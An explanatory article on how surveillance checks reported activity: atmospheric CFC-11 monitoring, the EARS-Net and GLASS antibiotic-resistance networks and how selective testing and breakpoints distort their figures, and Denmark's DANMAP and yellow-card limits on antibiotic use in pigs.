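According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities had also found and closed some illegal plants. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for producers, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production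 of CFC-11?*.

Emissions then dropped sharply. NOAA gives these estimates, in tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The global emission estimates have wide margins of error, mostly because CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is uncertain. An error in the lifetime shifts every year's estimate in the same direction, so the drop in emissions, 17,000 ± 7,000 tonnes, is better known than those margins suggest. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the drop. At Mauna Loa, the correlation between CFC-11 and other Asian pollutants had disappeared by the autumn of 2019, although winds were still bringing air from the same region. The pandemic did not cause the drop, since emissions had returned to their earlier level before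 the end of 2019.

It is harder to say how much of the drop the measurements caused. Montzka and colleagues think it probably came from stricter enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere. But China's inspections in 2018 and 2019 found only small amounts of CFC-11 compared with what the air measurements implied. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, two chemicals associated with making CFC-11, suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017 and 2018. Any fall in 2017 came before the May 2018 paper. The industry may have heard earlier, because Montzka's group had presented the slowdown at two conferences in 2016, under titles that left open whether emissions or the movement of air had caused it. The findings probably sped up the end of the new production, but the dates do not prove that they started the decline.

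### Why the check worked here

The CFC-11 case is a model for checking what people report about their own activity against a physical measurement they do not control. Nobody can take CFC-11 out of the world's air for the day of a measurement, the way a bank can shrink its balance sheet for a reporting date.

Few hazards are as easy to check as CFC-11. It has no natural source, so even a small amount of extra gas stands out, which would not be true of carbon dioxide. It lasts long enough to spread around the globe, so a handful of remote stations can track the world total. Its rate of removal is known well enough to calculate emissions from changes in its concentration. The treaty also made illegal production easier to identify, because almost no legal production was supposed to remain after 2010.

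NOAA and the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network, measured the gas separately. Between 2008 and 2012, NOAA's main instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's did. The difference is equivalent to nearly 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year, more than a third of the increase in emissions that Montzka later reported. Scientists had this reason to look for an error only because there were two networks. The disagreement became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration in 2016.

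Emissions rose from 2013, but the finding wasn't published until 2018. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because the researchers needed several years of data to separate new emissions from the effects of changing winds, and a strong El Niño in 2015–16 made that harder. Small violations might never show up, because the measurement error in a single year's global emissions is 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes. A secret plant that released 2,000 tonnes a year would be very hard to notice.

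The treaty limits how much CFC-11 factories make, but air measurements detect the gas only once it has escaped. Most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam, which will leak for decades. Allowing for this, Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The top of that range is more than double what developing countries together reported at their peak in the late 1990s. By the beginning of 2020, the new production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, the gas still held in foam and other products, so the hazard fell much more slowly than emissions did. If the production has stopped, the team expects limited damage to the ozone layer, with the extra chlorine amounting to less than 2.5% of what other gases contribute.

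### The monitoring network in 2025 and 2026

After the CFC-11 discovery, scientific advisers to the treaty concluded that regional monitoring was too sparse to find the sources of unexpected emissions, according to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Expanding the Watch*. A station should ideally be within about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres of the region it monitors, according to slides from the Ozone Secretariat. The Gosan and Hateruma stations happened to be near eastern China, but many industrial regions have no station nearby.

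Governments have moved slowly to fill the gaps. They have discussed regional monitoring in their decisions since 2021. *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky*, by the American environmental group NRDC, reports that they set aside $400,000 to evaluate possible sites, and that the treaty's fund for developing countries agreed to consider paying for three pilot projects. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat was still presenting an assessment of potential sites to fill "large gaps in monitoring". The governments next meet in November 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

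The stations that made the discovery depend heavily on US funding. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal, which Congress resisted, would have closed Mauna Loa and three other atmospheric stations, according to The Daily Climate's *Mauna Loa Observatory faces closure under Trump budget proposal*. NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory was still operating in June 2026, when it published its *GML Response to Panel Review Recommendations*. David Doniger, a lawyer at the NRDC, argued in E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* that countries need such a monitoring network, and a better one, to be confident that everyone is following the rules.

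## Antibiotic resistance surveillance: EARS-Net and GLASS

A handful of stations could track the world's CFC-11 because winds spread the gas around the globe. Bacteria spread less evenly, so one hospital can have an outbreak while another in the same city has none. Doctors can find out whether an infection resists a drug only by taking a sample and having a laboratory test it, so figures on antibiotic resistance depend on a very large number of individual decisions about which patients to test.

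Resistant bacteria survive drugs that would normally stop them. Two networks pool the results of tests for resistance. The European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network (EARS-Net) began in the late 1990s as EARSS, and the EU's European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) now runs it. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) in 2015. Both track resistant infections, which are an outcome, but GLASS has also collected data on antibiotic use since 2020.

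### From a patient to a percentage

Suppose a patient comes to hospital with a high fever, and a doctor suspects that bacteria have entered the patient's blood. If the doctor prescribes an antibiotic without sending a blood sample to the laboratory, the infection will not appear in the surveillance statistics.

The laboratory keeps the blood warm so that any bacteria multiply, then identifies what has grown. In this example, it is *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. A technician exposes it to rising concentrations of a drug and records the lowest one that stops it growing, here 4 milligrams per litre.

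The laboratory decides whether the bacterium is resistant by comparing that number with a cut-off, called a breakpoint. Experts set breakpoints based partly on how much of the drug a patient can safely take. If the breakpoint is 2 milligrams per litre, her bacterium counts as resistant. EUCAST, the European committee that sets breakpoints, also has a middle category for bacteria that a higher dose can still treat. EARS-Net generally doesn't count these as resistant.

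The next step removes repeat samples. Suppose ten patients have *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, another gut bacterium, which often causes infections in hospitals. Two of them have a resistant strain and stay in hospital longer, so doctors sample each of them five times and everyone else once. Ten of the 18 samples, or 56%, are resistant, although only 20% of the patients have a resistant infection. According to ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025), the network keeps only the first sample of each species per patient per year. The drawback is that if the woman's *E. coli* turns resistant during treatment, her later sample doesn't count that year.

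Her country then reports its results, and ECDC can calculate the percentage that are resistant. ECDC also estimates how common resistant infections are in the population:

infections per 100,000 people = resistant cases reported ÷ (population × coverage) × 100,000

If laboratories covering 40% of a country of 10 million people report 200 resistant cases, the estimated rate is 5 per 100,000 people, but if they actually cover 50%, the correct figure is 4. ECDC acknowledges that coverage is often hard to determine, because hospitals' catchment areas overlap and some patients seek treatment away from home.

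The percentage of bloodstream infections that are resistant can stay flat while the number of resistant infections rises, for example when an ageing population gets more infections overall. Taking more blood samples can also raise the number, because laboratories find infections they would otherwise have missed. ECDC therefore asks countries how many blood cultures their hospitals take.

### How the two networks differ

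| | EARS-Net | GLASS |
|---|---|---|
| Countries reporting | 30, the whole EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway (2024 data) | 104 (2023 data) |
| Infections | Blood and spinal fluid | Blood, urinary tract, gut, and gonorrhoea |
| Breakpoints | EUCAST only, since the 2019 data | Countries should follow international standards, but not all do |
| Main measure | Resistant infections per 100,000 people | Percentage of infections that are resistant, adjusted by a statistical model |

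EARS-Net deliberately excludes urine and wound samples because testing habits vary. Doctors in one country may test every urinary infection, while those in another test only the persistent ones. Blood is normally sterile, so any bacterium on EARS-Net's list that is found there probably matters clinically, and doctors' habits affect the results less. However, EARS-Net misses most everyday infections. GLASS includes them, but differences in who gets tested affect its data more.

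Organisers check the quality of European testing by sending laboratories bacteria whose resistance they already know and comparing the laboratories' results with the known answers. The Technical University of Denmark produced the latest report on this exercise, according to ECDC's *'Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025' published* (2026). Some laboratories that supplied data for 2024 did not take part in the exercise that year.

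Quality control is much weaker worldwide. According to WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), only 48 of the 104 countries said they had every core component that WHO recommends, including quality checks on both the national reference laboratory and the wider network. National data scored an average of 53.8% for completeness.

Unlike the two programmes at Mauna Loa, EARS-Net and GLASS can't serve as checks on each other, because ECDC passes EARS-Net's data on to GLASS. If their figures for Spain match, both may come from the same Spanish test results.

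### What GLASS reported in 2025

The 2025 report draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. WHO's statisticians estimated resistance for 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug, adjusting for coverage, the make-up of each population and the kinds of patients tested. The table shows some results for bloodstream infections. Cefotaxime is a third-generation cephalosporin, a class of antibiotics that doctors commonly use against serious infections. Imipenem is a carbapenem, a class that doctors try to save for infections that resist other drugs.

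| Bacterium and drug | Resistant worldwide, 2023 | Highest region | Change per year, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, third-generation cephalosporins | 44.8% | Africa, 70.7% | Stable |
| *Klebsiella*, cefotaxime | 55.2% | Africa, 77.8% | Stable |
| *Klebsiella*, imipenem | 16.7% | South-East Asia, 41.2% | +15.3% |
| *E. coli*, imipenem | 2.4% | South-East Asia, 17.5% | +12.5% |
| *Acinetobacter*, imipenem | 54.3% | Eastern Mediterranean, 66.5% | +5.3% |
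| *Staphylococcus aureus*, methicillin | 27.1% | Eastern Mediterranean, 50.3% | Stable |

The yearly changes are relative, not percentage points. At 15.3% a year, the resistant share of *Klebsiella* doubles in about five years. Imipenem-resistant *E. coli* is still rare, but its share would double in about six years at the present rate, which shows how a growing hazard can look small when judged only by its current level.

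The headline finding that about one infection in six was resistant comes from the median resistance across the 93 combinations, which was 17.2%. The median counts a rare combination as much as a common one, so it is not the share of all infections that were resistant, and the two can differ widely. For gonorrhoea, WHO puts median resistance at 1 in 125 because resistance to four of the six drugs is under 1%, yet 75% of infections resist a fifth drug, ciprofloxacin. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the figure for one drug and one bacterium, which the median does not provide.

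WHO's finding that resistance rose in 40% of the combinations it tracked over time depends on how the combinations are counted. The report's main trend chart shows ten pairs of bacterium and drug, and resistance clearly rose in four. Counting each type of infection separately gives 16 combinations, of which seven (44%) rose. Both counts reflect the same four problems: imipenem resistance in *Klebsiella*, *E. coli* and *Acinetobacter*, and ciprofloxacin resistance in *Salmonella*. Three of the four involve imipenem, a carbapenem, which makes the result more worrying than the percentage alone.

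### Europe's results and its 2030 targets

In 2023 EU governments set five targets for 2030. Two concern antibiotic use, and the EU has not yet met either. The other three concern bloodstream infections, and ECDC's Giske, Diaz Högberg and colleagues report the 2025 results in *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (2026). The table takes their figures from UA.News' *Frequency of antibiotic-resistant infections increased in the EU in 2025*.

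| Infections per 100,000 people | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2019 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S. aureus* resistant to methicillin (MRSA) | 4.50 | 4.56 | −19% | 4.79 |
| *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins | 11.08 | 12.13 | +16.4% | 9.38 |
| *Klebsiella* resistant to carbapenems | 3.50 | 3.75 | +72% | 2.07 |

To meet the *Klebsiella* target, the EU would have to cut these infections by 45% in five years. They are still uncommon, at roughly 17,000 a year in a population of about 450 million, but UA.News' *Klebsiella-caused bloodstream infections in the EU rise 72%* gives a usual death rate of 40% to 70%.

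More testing might explain part of the 16% rise in *E. coli*, but it seems unlikely to explain the 72% increase. If hospitals had found more infections only because they took more blood samples, they should have found more MRSA too, but MRSA fell. The switch to a common standard doesn't distort comparisons with the baseline year either, because EARS-Net has accepted only EUCAST's breakpoints since the 2019 data.

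In Știrile ProTV's *O bacterie rezistentă la antibiotice se răspândește în spitalele din Europa*, Christian Giske offers a biological reason why resistant *Klebsiella* has spread while MRSA declined. He says *Klebsiella* lives in the gut and may have larger reservoirs in the body, so hygiene measures that work against MRSA may not be enough. Even MRSA has been rising slowly again for two years, according to Libnanews' *Antibioresistance* (2026).

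National rates also vary widely around the EU average. In 2024 the rate of carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* ranged from 0.02 per 100,000 in one country to 20.31 in another. By 2025 only five countries had met their national targets for it, while three had met their targets for *E. coli* and fourteen for MRSA, according to Head Topics' *EU Antimicrobial Targets Missed as Drug-Resistant Infections Surge*.

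EARS-Net has given governments a clear, early warning about *Klebsiella*, but it can't make them act on it. The EU's targets are in a non-binding Council recommendation, and hospitals need staff, isolation rooms and laboratories to meet them. In November 2025, ECDC's *Time to act and not react* reported that the EU was off track on four of the five targets. A year later, it was still meeting only one.

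### How selective testing distorts the figures

The largest uncertainty in these figures comes from the first step, the decision to take a sample. Suppose 1,000 people in a district have the same infection and 100 of them have a resistant strain. A clinic that tests all of them will correctly report 10% resistance.

Now suppose that the clinic tests only patients whose first treatment failed. Treatment failed for 80 of the 100 patients with resistant strains and for 90 of the remaining 900, for other reasons. The clinic tests these 170 people, finds 80 resistant infections and reports 47% resistance, without any laboratory error or manipulation of the data.

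The size of this error follows a simple rule, if one uses odds (resistant infections divided by non-resistant ones):

reported odds = true odds × (share of resistant infections tested ÷ share of other infections tested)

For every 100 resistant infections here, there are 900 others, so the true resistance rate is 10%. The clinic tests 80% of the resistant infections and only 10% of the others, which gives 80 resistant infections for every 90 others in its results. This multiplies the odds of resistance by eight and raises the measured rate to 47%.

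Selective testing can make a country look worse than it is on one measure and better than it is on the other. The clinic's percentage is far too high, but an estimate of resistant infections per 100,000 people would be too low, because the clinic has found only 80 of the 100 resistant infections. Targets based on the number of infections also give hospitals an incentive to take fewer blood samples, which would improve their figures. A falling blood culture rate might reveal this, but informal checks won't.

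Changes in testing can also produce false trends. If the clinic gets enough money to test everyone, its reported resistance drops from 47% to 10% even though the bacteria haven't changed. Something similar may be happening on a larger scale. WHO found that the number of bloodstream infections with test results rose by a median of 20% a year between 2016 and 2023. If the extra tests reached patients with milder infections, they would tend to lower the resistance percentages, yet reported carbapenem resistance still rose. But some of the new data may come from hospitals with unusually severe cases, which would tend to raise the percentages.

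### Moving breakpoints and missing countries

Changing a breakpoint can abruptly change the reported resistance rate. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 samples of a bacterium. A drug concentration of 1 milligram per litre or less stops 880 of them, 40 more need 2 milligrams, and the remaining 80 need more than that. With a breakpoint of 2, only those 80 count as resistant, so the rate is 8%. If experts decide that patients infected with the middle 40 don't recover reliably and lower the breakpoint to 1, those samples count as resistant too, and the rate becomes 12%. The new figure may be a better guide to treatment, but a graph that joins the two figures will show resistance rising by half even though the bacteria haven't changed.

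When a breakpoint changes, a surveillance network that had kept the measured concentrations could apply the new breakpoint to old samples, much as Keeling's laboratory kept its old reference gases to compare with the new ones. EARS-Net mostly can't do this because, for much of its data, laboratories reported only a label such as "resistant". Before 2019 it also accepted labels based on other standards, so longer European trends call for more caution than those that start in 2019.

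Countries that join or leave can also distort the trend. If 25 countries with an average resistance of 10% report in the first year, and 79 more with an average of 20% join later, the simple average rises to almost 18% even if resistance hasn't changed anywhere. GLASS grew from 25 countries in 2016 to 104 in 2023, so a raw average over those years would be a poor measure of how resistance changed.

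ECDC adjusts its comparisons when data are missing. EARS-Net stopped collecting British data from 2020 onwards, when Britain left the EU, and ECDC's current report also leaves Britain out of the earlier years. France did not supply some detailed results for 2023, so ECDC estimated them. Countries may also correct their old data, which probably explains why the 2024 rate for *E. coli* was 11.03 when ECDC first published it and 11.08 a year later.

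WHO has a harder job because its coverage of some regions is thin. In 2023, only 7 of the 35 countries in its Americas region and 10 of the 27 in the Western Pacific reported data, compared with 10 of the 11 in South-East Asia. The reporting countries have over 70% of the world's population, but modelled estimates for the other countries can only be informed guesses.

### High resistance where surveillance is weakest

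Countries that test the least report the most resistance. Across 95 countries, WHO found a correlation of −0.74 between the number of bloodstream infections tested per million people and the median percentage that were resistant. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one falls in perfect step as the other rises.)

Part of this is probably an artifact of selective testing. In countries with few laboratories, the data often come from a handful of large referral hospitals, whose patients are sicker and have often tried several drugs already. *E. coli* resistance to third-generation cephalosporins is 70.7% in WHO's African region and 44.8% worldwide. By the rule for odds, selection alone could explain that gap if resistant infections were about three times as likely as others to be tested. That is quite possible where doctors send samples only after a treatment fails. WHO has adjusted these figures,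 but it can adjust only for differences that hospitals record.

There are also good reasons to think resistance really is higher in these places. WHO notes that doctors without a laboratory often prescribe broad-spectrum drugs as a precaution, which encourages resistance. Crowded wards, poor sanitation and weak infection control help resistant bacteria spread. Resistance is also lower in countries with better access to basic health services, with a correlation of −0.77, but those countries also test more people, so the correlation can't show whether resistance is really lower there.

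I would therefore read the dark areas on a map of reported resistance as places where both resistance and uncertainty are high. I wouldn't dismiss them as artefacts, but I also wouldn't tell a doctor in a small-town clinic that seven in ten of her *E. coli* patients will have resistant infections.

### Adjustment, surveys and sequencing

Statistical adjustment works well when the records show how the tested patients differ from the rest. Suppose resistance is 30% in people over 65 and 10% in younger people, and the older group makes up 80% of those tested but only 40% of those infected. The raw figure is 26%, but weighting each group by its share of infections lowers it to 18%. If doctors in both groups test only patients whose treatment failed, however, the percentages for both groups are too high, and reweighting by age won't reveal the error.

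A periodic survey can show how misleading routine figures are. If the clinic in the earlier example tested every patient for one month, it would find the true rate of 10% and could compare its routine figures with it. This costs far less than testing everyone all year, but the result becomes outdated as doctors' habits change.

Sequencing a bacterium's genes can show whether twenty resistant infections came from one strain passing between patients, which calls for better hygiene, or from many unrelated strains. It also avoids part of the breakpoint problem, because resistance genes stay the same when a committee moves a cut-off. ECDC surveyed carbapenem-resistant bacteria in 2025 and published early findings on their resistance genes in *Changing carbapenemase distribution in Klebsiella pneumoniae and Escherichia coli in the EU/EEA* (2026). ECDC's director, Pamela Rendi-Wagner, says that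 faster genetic surveillance allows earlier action to stop transmission (cash.ch, *ECDC: Resistente Keime verbreiten sich in Europa*). However, laboratories can sequence only the bacteria they receive, so sequencing misses infections in patients who were never tested.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

All of these remedies need working laboratories, which are scarce where the uncertainty is greatest. WHO cites a study of 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa in which only 1.3% of clinical laboratories were designated to test for bacteria. Only 18% of those, or about one in 430 of all the clinical laboratories, had automated equipment for testing resistance.

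Foreign aid has paid for much of the surveillance in poorer countries, and it shrank just as GLASS had become large enough to produce global estimates. In January 2025 the United States, then WHO's largest donor, gave notice that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. In July 2025 Britain announced that it would stop funding the Fleming Fund, an aid programme supporting laboratories and resistance surveillance in Africa and Asia.

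The 2025 GLASS report is too early to show the damage to the system, because its data end in 2023. The damage may also be hard to recognise in later data. A hospital that can no longer afford routine tests will probably save them for its sickest patients, which will raise its reported resistance. If countries with high resistance stop reporting, a raw global average will fall. These two errors could cancel out, leaving a steady figure based on much less information.

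EARS-Net is less exposed because the EU funds ECDC and the laboratories belong to national health systems. All 30 countries reported in 2025. WHO wants other countries to pay for surveillance mainly from their own budgets too, with international funds filling the gaps. The poorest countries would then have to fund tests that mostly benefit future patients when they also need money for current patients' drugs.

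## Denmark: counting antibiotic use and resistance together

EARS-Net can show that resistant *Klebsiella* is spreading in European hospitals, but it doesn't record which antibiotics patients took beforehand. Denmark has tracked both antibiotic use (an input) and resistance (an outcome) since 1995, in animals as well as people. Since 2010 it has also set a limit on antibiotic use at pig farms, above which the authorities intervene.

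Animals received 63% by weight of the antibiotics prescribed in Denmark in 2024, according to Duarte, Pessoa and colleagues' *Summary DANMAP 2024* (2025). DTU National Food Institute's *Antibiotic use and resistance in Danish pig production* (2026) explains that resistance can pass from livestock to people when resistant bacteria such as salmonella spread, or when bacteria transfer their resistance genes to other bacteria.

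### The Swann report of 1969

Britain legalised low doses of antibiotics in animal feed in 1953 because they made animals grow faster. In 1968, after serious outbreaks of salmonella that resisted several drugs, the government set up a committee under Michael Swann (Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics, *A History of Antibiotic Abuse*). *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) reports that some of the warnings about resistance had come from experts who identified strains of bacteria by the viruses that attack them. The committee recommended that farmers stop using an antibiotic for growth if doctors also used it, or if it made bacteria resistant to drugs that doctors used.

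The government still described this as the basis of its policy in 1986, in an answer to Parliament printed in Hansard's *Antibiotics Swann Report*. But the committee had made no proposals on routine doses to prevent disease, as Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics' *"Swann song" for routine antibiotic use* points out. A drug withdrawn from feed as a growth promoter could therefore be added again as a preventive medicine. The *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*, from the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, notes that the distinction between growth promotion and prevention has not always been clear. *UK faces weakest antibiotics regulations in Europe* (2019), from the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, claimed that British farms still used more antibiotics than before the Swann report, even after halving their use in recent years. However, total use also depends on how many animals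 farmers keep.

Avoparcin exposed another weakness in Swann's rule, which a government could apply only if somebody tested bacteria from farms. The rule covered this growth promoter in principle. Farmers used it for decades, and no doctor prescribed it, but it is chemically related to vancomycin, which by 1995 was one of the few drugs left for some hospital infections with enterococci, a group of gut bacteria. In 1993 researchers in Britain reported vancomycin-resistant enterococci outside hospitals, and others soon found them in Germany and Denmark.

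### DANMAP and VetStat

Denmark banned avoparcin in May 1995. That September, its health and food ministries set up the Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Programme (DANMAP) to track antibiotic use and resistance in animals, food and people. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) describes its first 11 years. DANMAP reports the same kind of percentages as EARS-Net and GLASS, but many of its samples come from healthy animals at slaughter. Nobody chooses those animals because a treatment has failed, so DANMAP largely avoids the selective testing that distorts hospital figures.

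The data on use were much cruder at first. Manufacturers and importers reported their sales, which did not show whether a drug had gone to pigs, cattle or chickens. In 2000 the government started VetStat, a database of prescription records from pharmacies, feed mills and vets. Each record lists the farm, the species and age group, the type of disease, the drug and amount, the date and the vet. *Risk factors associated with diarrhea in Danish commercial mink* cites an estimate that VetStat covers more than 99% of veterinary antibiotics.

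Farmers don't report their own use, so they can't leave a purchase out. Vets who profit from the drugs might still have a reason to overprescribe, but Denmark limited that profit to 5–10% in 1995, according to *Comparison of the antimicrobial consumption in weaning pigs in Danish sow herds*.

### What happened after the avoparcin ban

The ban gave researchers a natural experiment because use of the antibiotic stopped abruptly while DANMAP was measuring resistance. Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that 73% of *Enterococcus faecium* samples from broilers (chickens raised for meat) were resistant to vancomycin in 1995, compared with 6% in 2000. By 2005 the share was below 3%. In pigs it was about 20% in 1995 and still about 20% in 1997, two years after the ban.

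The pigs were still getting tylosin, an antibiotic from a different class, the macrolides, used both to promote growth and to treat disease. Nearly all the vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium* in Danish pigs belonged to one strain, which carried the genes for resistance to vancomycin and macrolides on the same mobile piece of DNA. Tylosin suppressed bacteria that lacked this DNA, so it favoured vancomycin resistance even though the pigs no longer received anything like vancomycin. Farmers cut their use of tylosin sharply in 1998, and by 2000 vancomycin resistance in pigs had fallen to 6%.

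To interpret changes in resistance after the avoparcin ban, an analyst needs figures for every drug that favours the resistant strain, separated by species. Anyone who had compared only avoparcin use with resistance in pigs would have concluded in 1997 that the ban had failed, or that avoparcin had never been the problem. The broiler figures alone would have suggested that resistance fades soon after farmers stop using the drug.

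Timing alone could not have singled out tylosin, because the use of several growth promoters fell at once. Danish producers stopped giving any growth promoters to broilers and larger pigs in February 1998, and had stopped using them altogether by the end of 1999 (Evans and Wegener, 2003, *Antimicrobial Growth Promoters and Salmonella spp., Campylobacter spp. in Poultry and Swine*). The linked genes make tylosin the most likely explanation.

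Resistance also hadn't disappeared. Fifteen years after the EU banned avoparcin, researchers still found vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium* in 47% of broiler droppings, according to *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*. They used a method that encourages resistant bacteria to multiply before testing, whereas DANMAP tests *E. faecium* without favouring resistant ones. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand is resistant in every flock. DANMAP's method would report about 0.1% resistance, while the more sensitive method could find resistance in every flock. Both results would be correct, because DANMAP measures how common resistance is and the other method checks whether any remains. If farmers started using avoparcin again, the remaining resistant bacteria could multiply.

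The ban seems to have done farmers little harm. Evans and Wegener found less salmonella in broilers and pigs, although critics had feared more disease. A 2002 WHO report found only a small effect on pig production, according to *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics*.

### Published warnings and legal limits

Hammerum and colleagues, many of whom worked at the institutes that run DANMAP, listed what had followed from its findings by 2007. They reported that three legal measures on farm drugs had all worked. Two were bans on the growth promoters avoparcin and virginiamycin, and the third was a 2002 rule on fluoroquinolones, a class of drugs important in human medicine. Vets could give fluoroquinolones to food animals only if a laboratory showed that the infection resisted every other drug registered for that species. Fluoroquinolone use in cattle, pigs and poultry fell from 114 kg in 2001 to 18 kg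 in 2005.

The main response to doctors' prescribing was to publish the figures and hope that doctors would change it. Of five such campaigns, one worked, three did not, and it was too early to judge the fifth. Hospitals used 39% more antibiotics per bed-day in 2004 than in 1997, although much of this increase came from treating more patients in shorter stays. A doctor with a sick patient has a harder choice than a farmer who wants faster growth, so the comparison between them is rough. Still, good data on an input do not ensure action, as the United States later showed with its complete records of opioid shipments.

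Growth promoters made up more than half of animal antibiotic use in 1994. After they were banned, vets could still prescribe antibiotics for disease, and use in pigs rose by 27% from 2002 to 2004. Some of these prescriptions may have replaced growth promoters, especially for young pigs, which often get diarrhoea after weaning. But the rise came several years after the ban, and large regional differences suggested local causes.

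### The yellow card

In January 2010, with use still rising, the Danish food minister decided to set limits for individual farms. Under the "yellow card" scheme, the authorities calculate each farm's use from VetStat:

daily doses per 100 pigs per day = doses bought ÷ (number of pigs × days) × 100

They compare the average over nine months with a threshold for each age group. The first thresholds were twice the average use. Lopes Antunes and Jensen (2020), in *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage*, give the later ones:

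| Cards issued from | Sows and piglets | Weaners (7–30 kg) | Finishers (over 30 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 5.2 | 28 | 8 |
| June 2013 | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| November 2014 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 5.9 |
| April 2017 | 4.1 | 21.8 | 5.6 |
| January 2018 | 3.8 | 20.2 | 5.2 |

A farm with 2,000 weaners could at first buy about 151,000 daily doses in nine months without exceeding the limit. From 2018 it could buy about 109,000. (The authorities also changed how they counted a dose, so the rows are not strictly comparable.)

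A farmer who gets a yellow card has nine months to bring antibiotic use below the threshold. If that fails, a second vet helps draw up a plan, which may include vaccination or changes in how the farm is run, and officials visit every quarter. The farmer pays for all of it. The authorities can withdraw the card if the database was wrong or a major outbreak justified the treatment.

Antibiotic use fell before any farmer had received a card. At the end of June 2010, the authorities began sending warning letters to farmers near or over the limits. On farms that had been heavy users in 2008–09, antibiotic use in weaners and finishers dropped by about half between spring 2010 and the first half of 2011. National use per pig fell by 25% from 2009 to 2011, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*. The goal had been a 10% cut by 2013.

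Part of the drop among heavy users would probably have happened anyway. Some of those farms must have had an unusual outbreak in 2008 or 2009, and their use would have returned to normal afterwards. By the same logic, use among the lightest users should have increased, and it did slightly. But a return to normal can't easily explain why so many heavy users cut back just as the letters arrived, or why the national figure fell too.

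### Ways to stay under the threshold

Before 2014, vets could lower a farm's calculated antibiotic use by switching brands, because the authorities set the daily dose separately for each product and two brands of the same drug could have different official doses. If one brand's dose was 10 milligrams per kilogram of pig and another's was 20, the same weight of drug counted as half as many doses when the vet prescribed the second. Lopes Antunes and Jensen found that prescriptions shifted in 2011 and 2013 towards products that counted as fewer doses. Their own calculation, with the same dose definitions throughout, showed use rising from 2012 to 2014. The authorities closed this loophole in 2014 by giving equivalent products the same dose.

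Overstating the number of pigs also makes a farm's antibiotic use look lower. The scheme takes this number from a farm register, which lists far too many finishers for many farms. If the register listed 1,500 finishers for a farm that had 1,000, a true rate of 7.5 would appear as 5, just under the 2018 limit. It is unclear how many of these entries are deliberate and how many are merely out of date. Lopes Antunes and Jensen could see the discrepancy because they took their pig numbers from a separate database in which farmers account for manure.

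Farms also changed which drugs they used. By 2018, pigs were receiving much less tetracycline and colistin but more macrolides and aminoglycosides, as Food Safety News' *Danish levels of antimicrobial resistance in animals and meat stable* (2019) reported. Since 2016 the scheme has steered these choices by weighting doses, so that a dose of colistin, a fluoroquinolone or a cephalosporin counts as ten and a dose of tetracycline as 1.5. This protects the drugs that matter most to people, but makes a farm's score harder to interpret. A farm that switches from tetracycline to an unweighted drug can cut its score by a third without treating fewer pigs.

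The threshold left out zinc oxide, which farmers widely gave to newly weaned pigs against diarrhoea. The EU withdrew it in June 2022. Danish pig farms used more aminoglycosides around that time, and Duarte and colleagues think the ban probably contributed. It was not the only cause, because their use had already risen by 2021 and DTU National Food Institute (2024) attributes much of the increase in antibiotics for piglets to higher production. Farmers may have used zinc because it worked, not to avoid a yellow card. Either way, some of the earlier low antibiotic use seems to have depended on a substance the scheme did not count.

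The authorities also cannot tell from a limit on doses whether the treated pigs were ill. In autumn 2024 inspectors checked 50 pig farms and penalised 22, according to Világgazdaság's *Antibiotikum botrány* (2026). They warned 22% of the farms that routine use was illegal. On 44% of the inspected farms, more than 95% of piglets had received antibiotics in their first week, mostly on a vet's prescription. The inspectors had targeted these farms, so the figures are not representative of Danish pig farming as a whole.

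### Use and resistance in the latest figures

Danish animals received 87.5 tonnes of antibiotics in 2024, about 16% less than in 2015, though the total rose slightly in both 2023 and 2024. Pigs received 73.4 tonnes of the 2024 total. On an average day that year, 3.3% of all pigs and 11.6% of weaners were under treatment. The share for all pigs was 3.7% in 2010, but heavy users had already begun cutting back that year, so the comparison understates the scheme's effect.

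Denmark missed its target of cutting antibiotic use in pigs by 2% a year from 2019, even after extending the deadline to 2023. This may be partly because thresholds well above average use put little pressure on ordinary farms. The new target is an 8% cut by the end of 2027. To reach it, the government proposed lowering the yellow card threshold by 20% from the start of 2026 (3tres3, *Denmark to significantly lower antibiotic use limit in pigs*, 2025).

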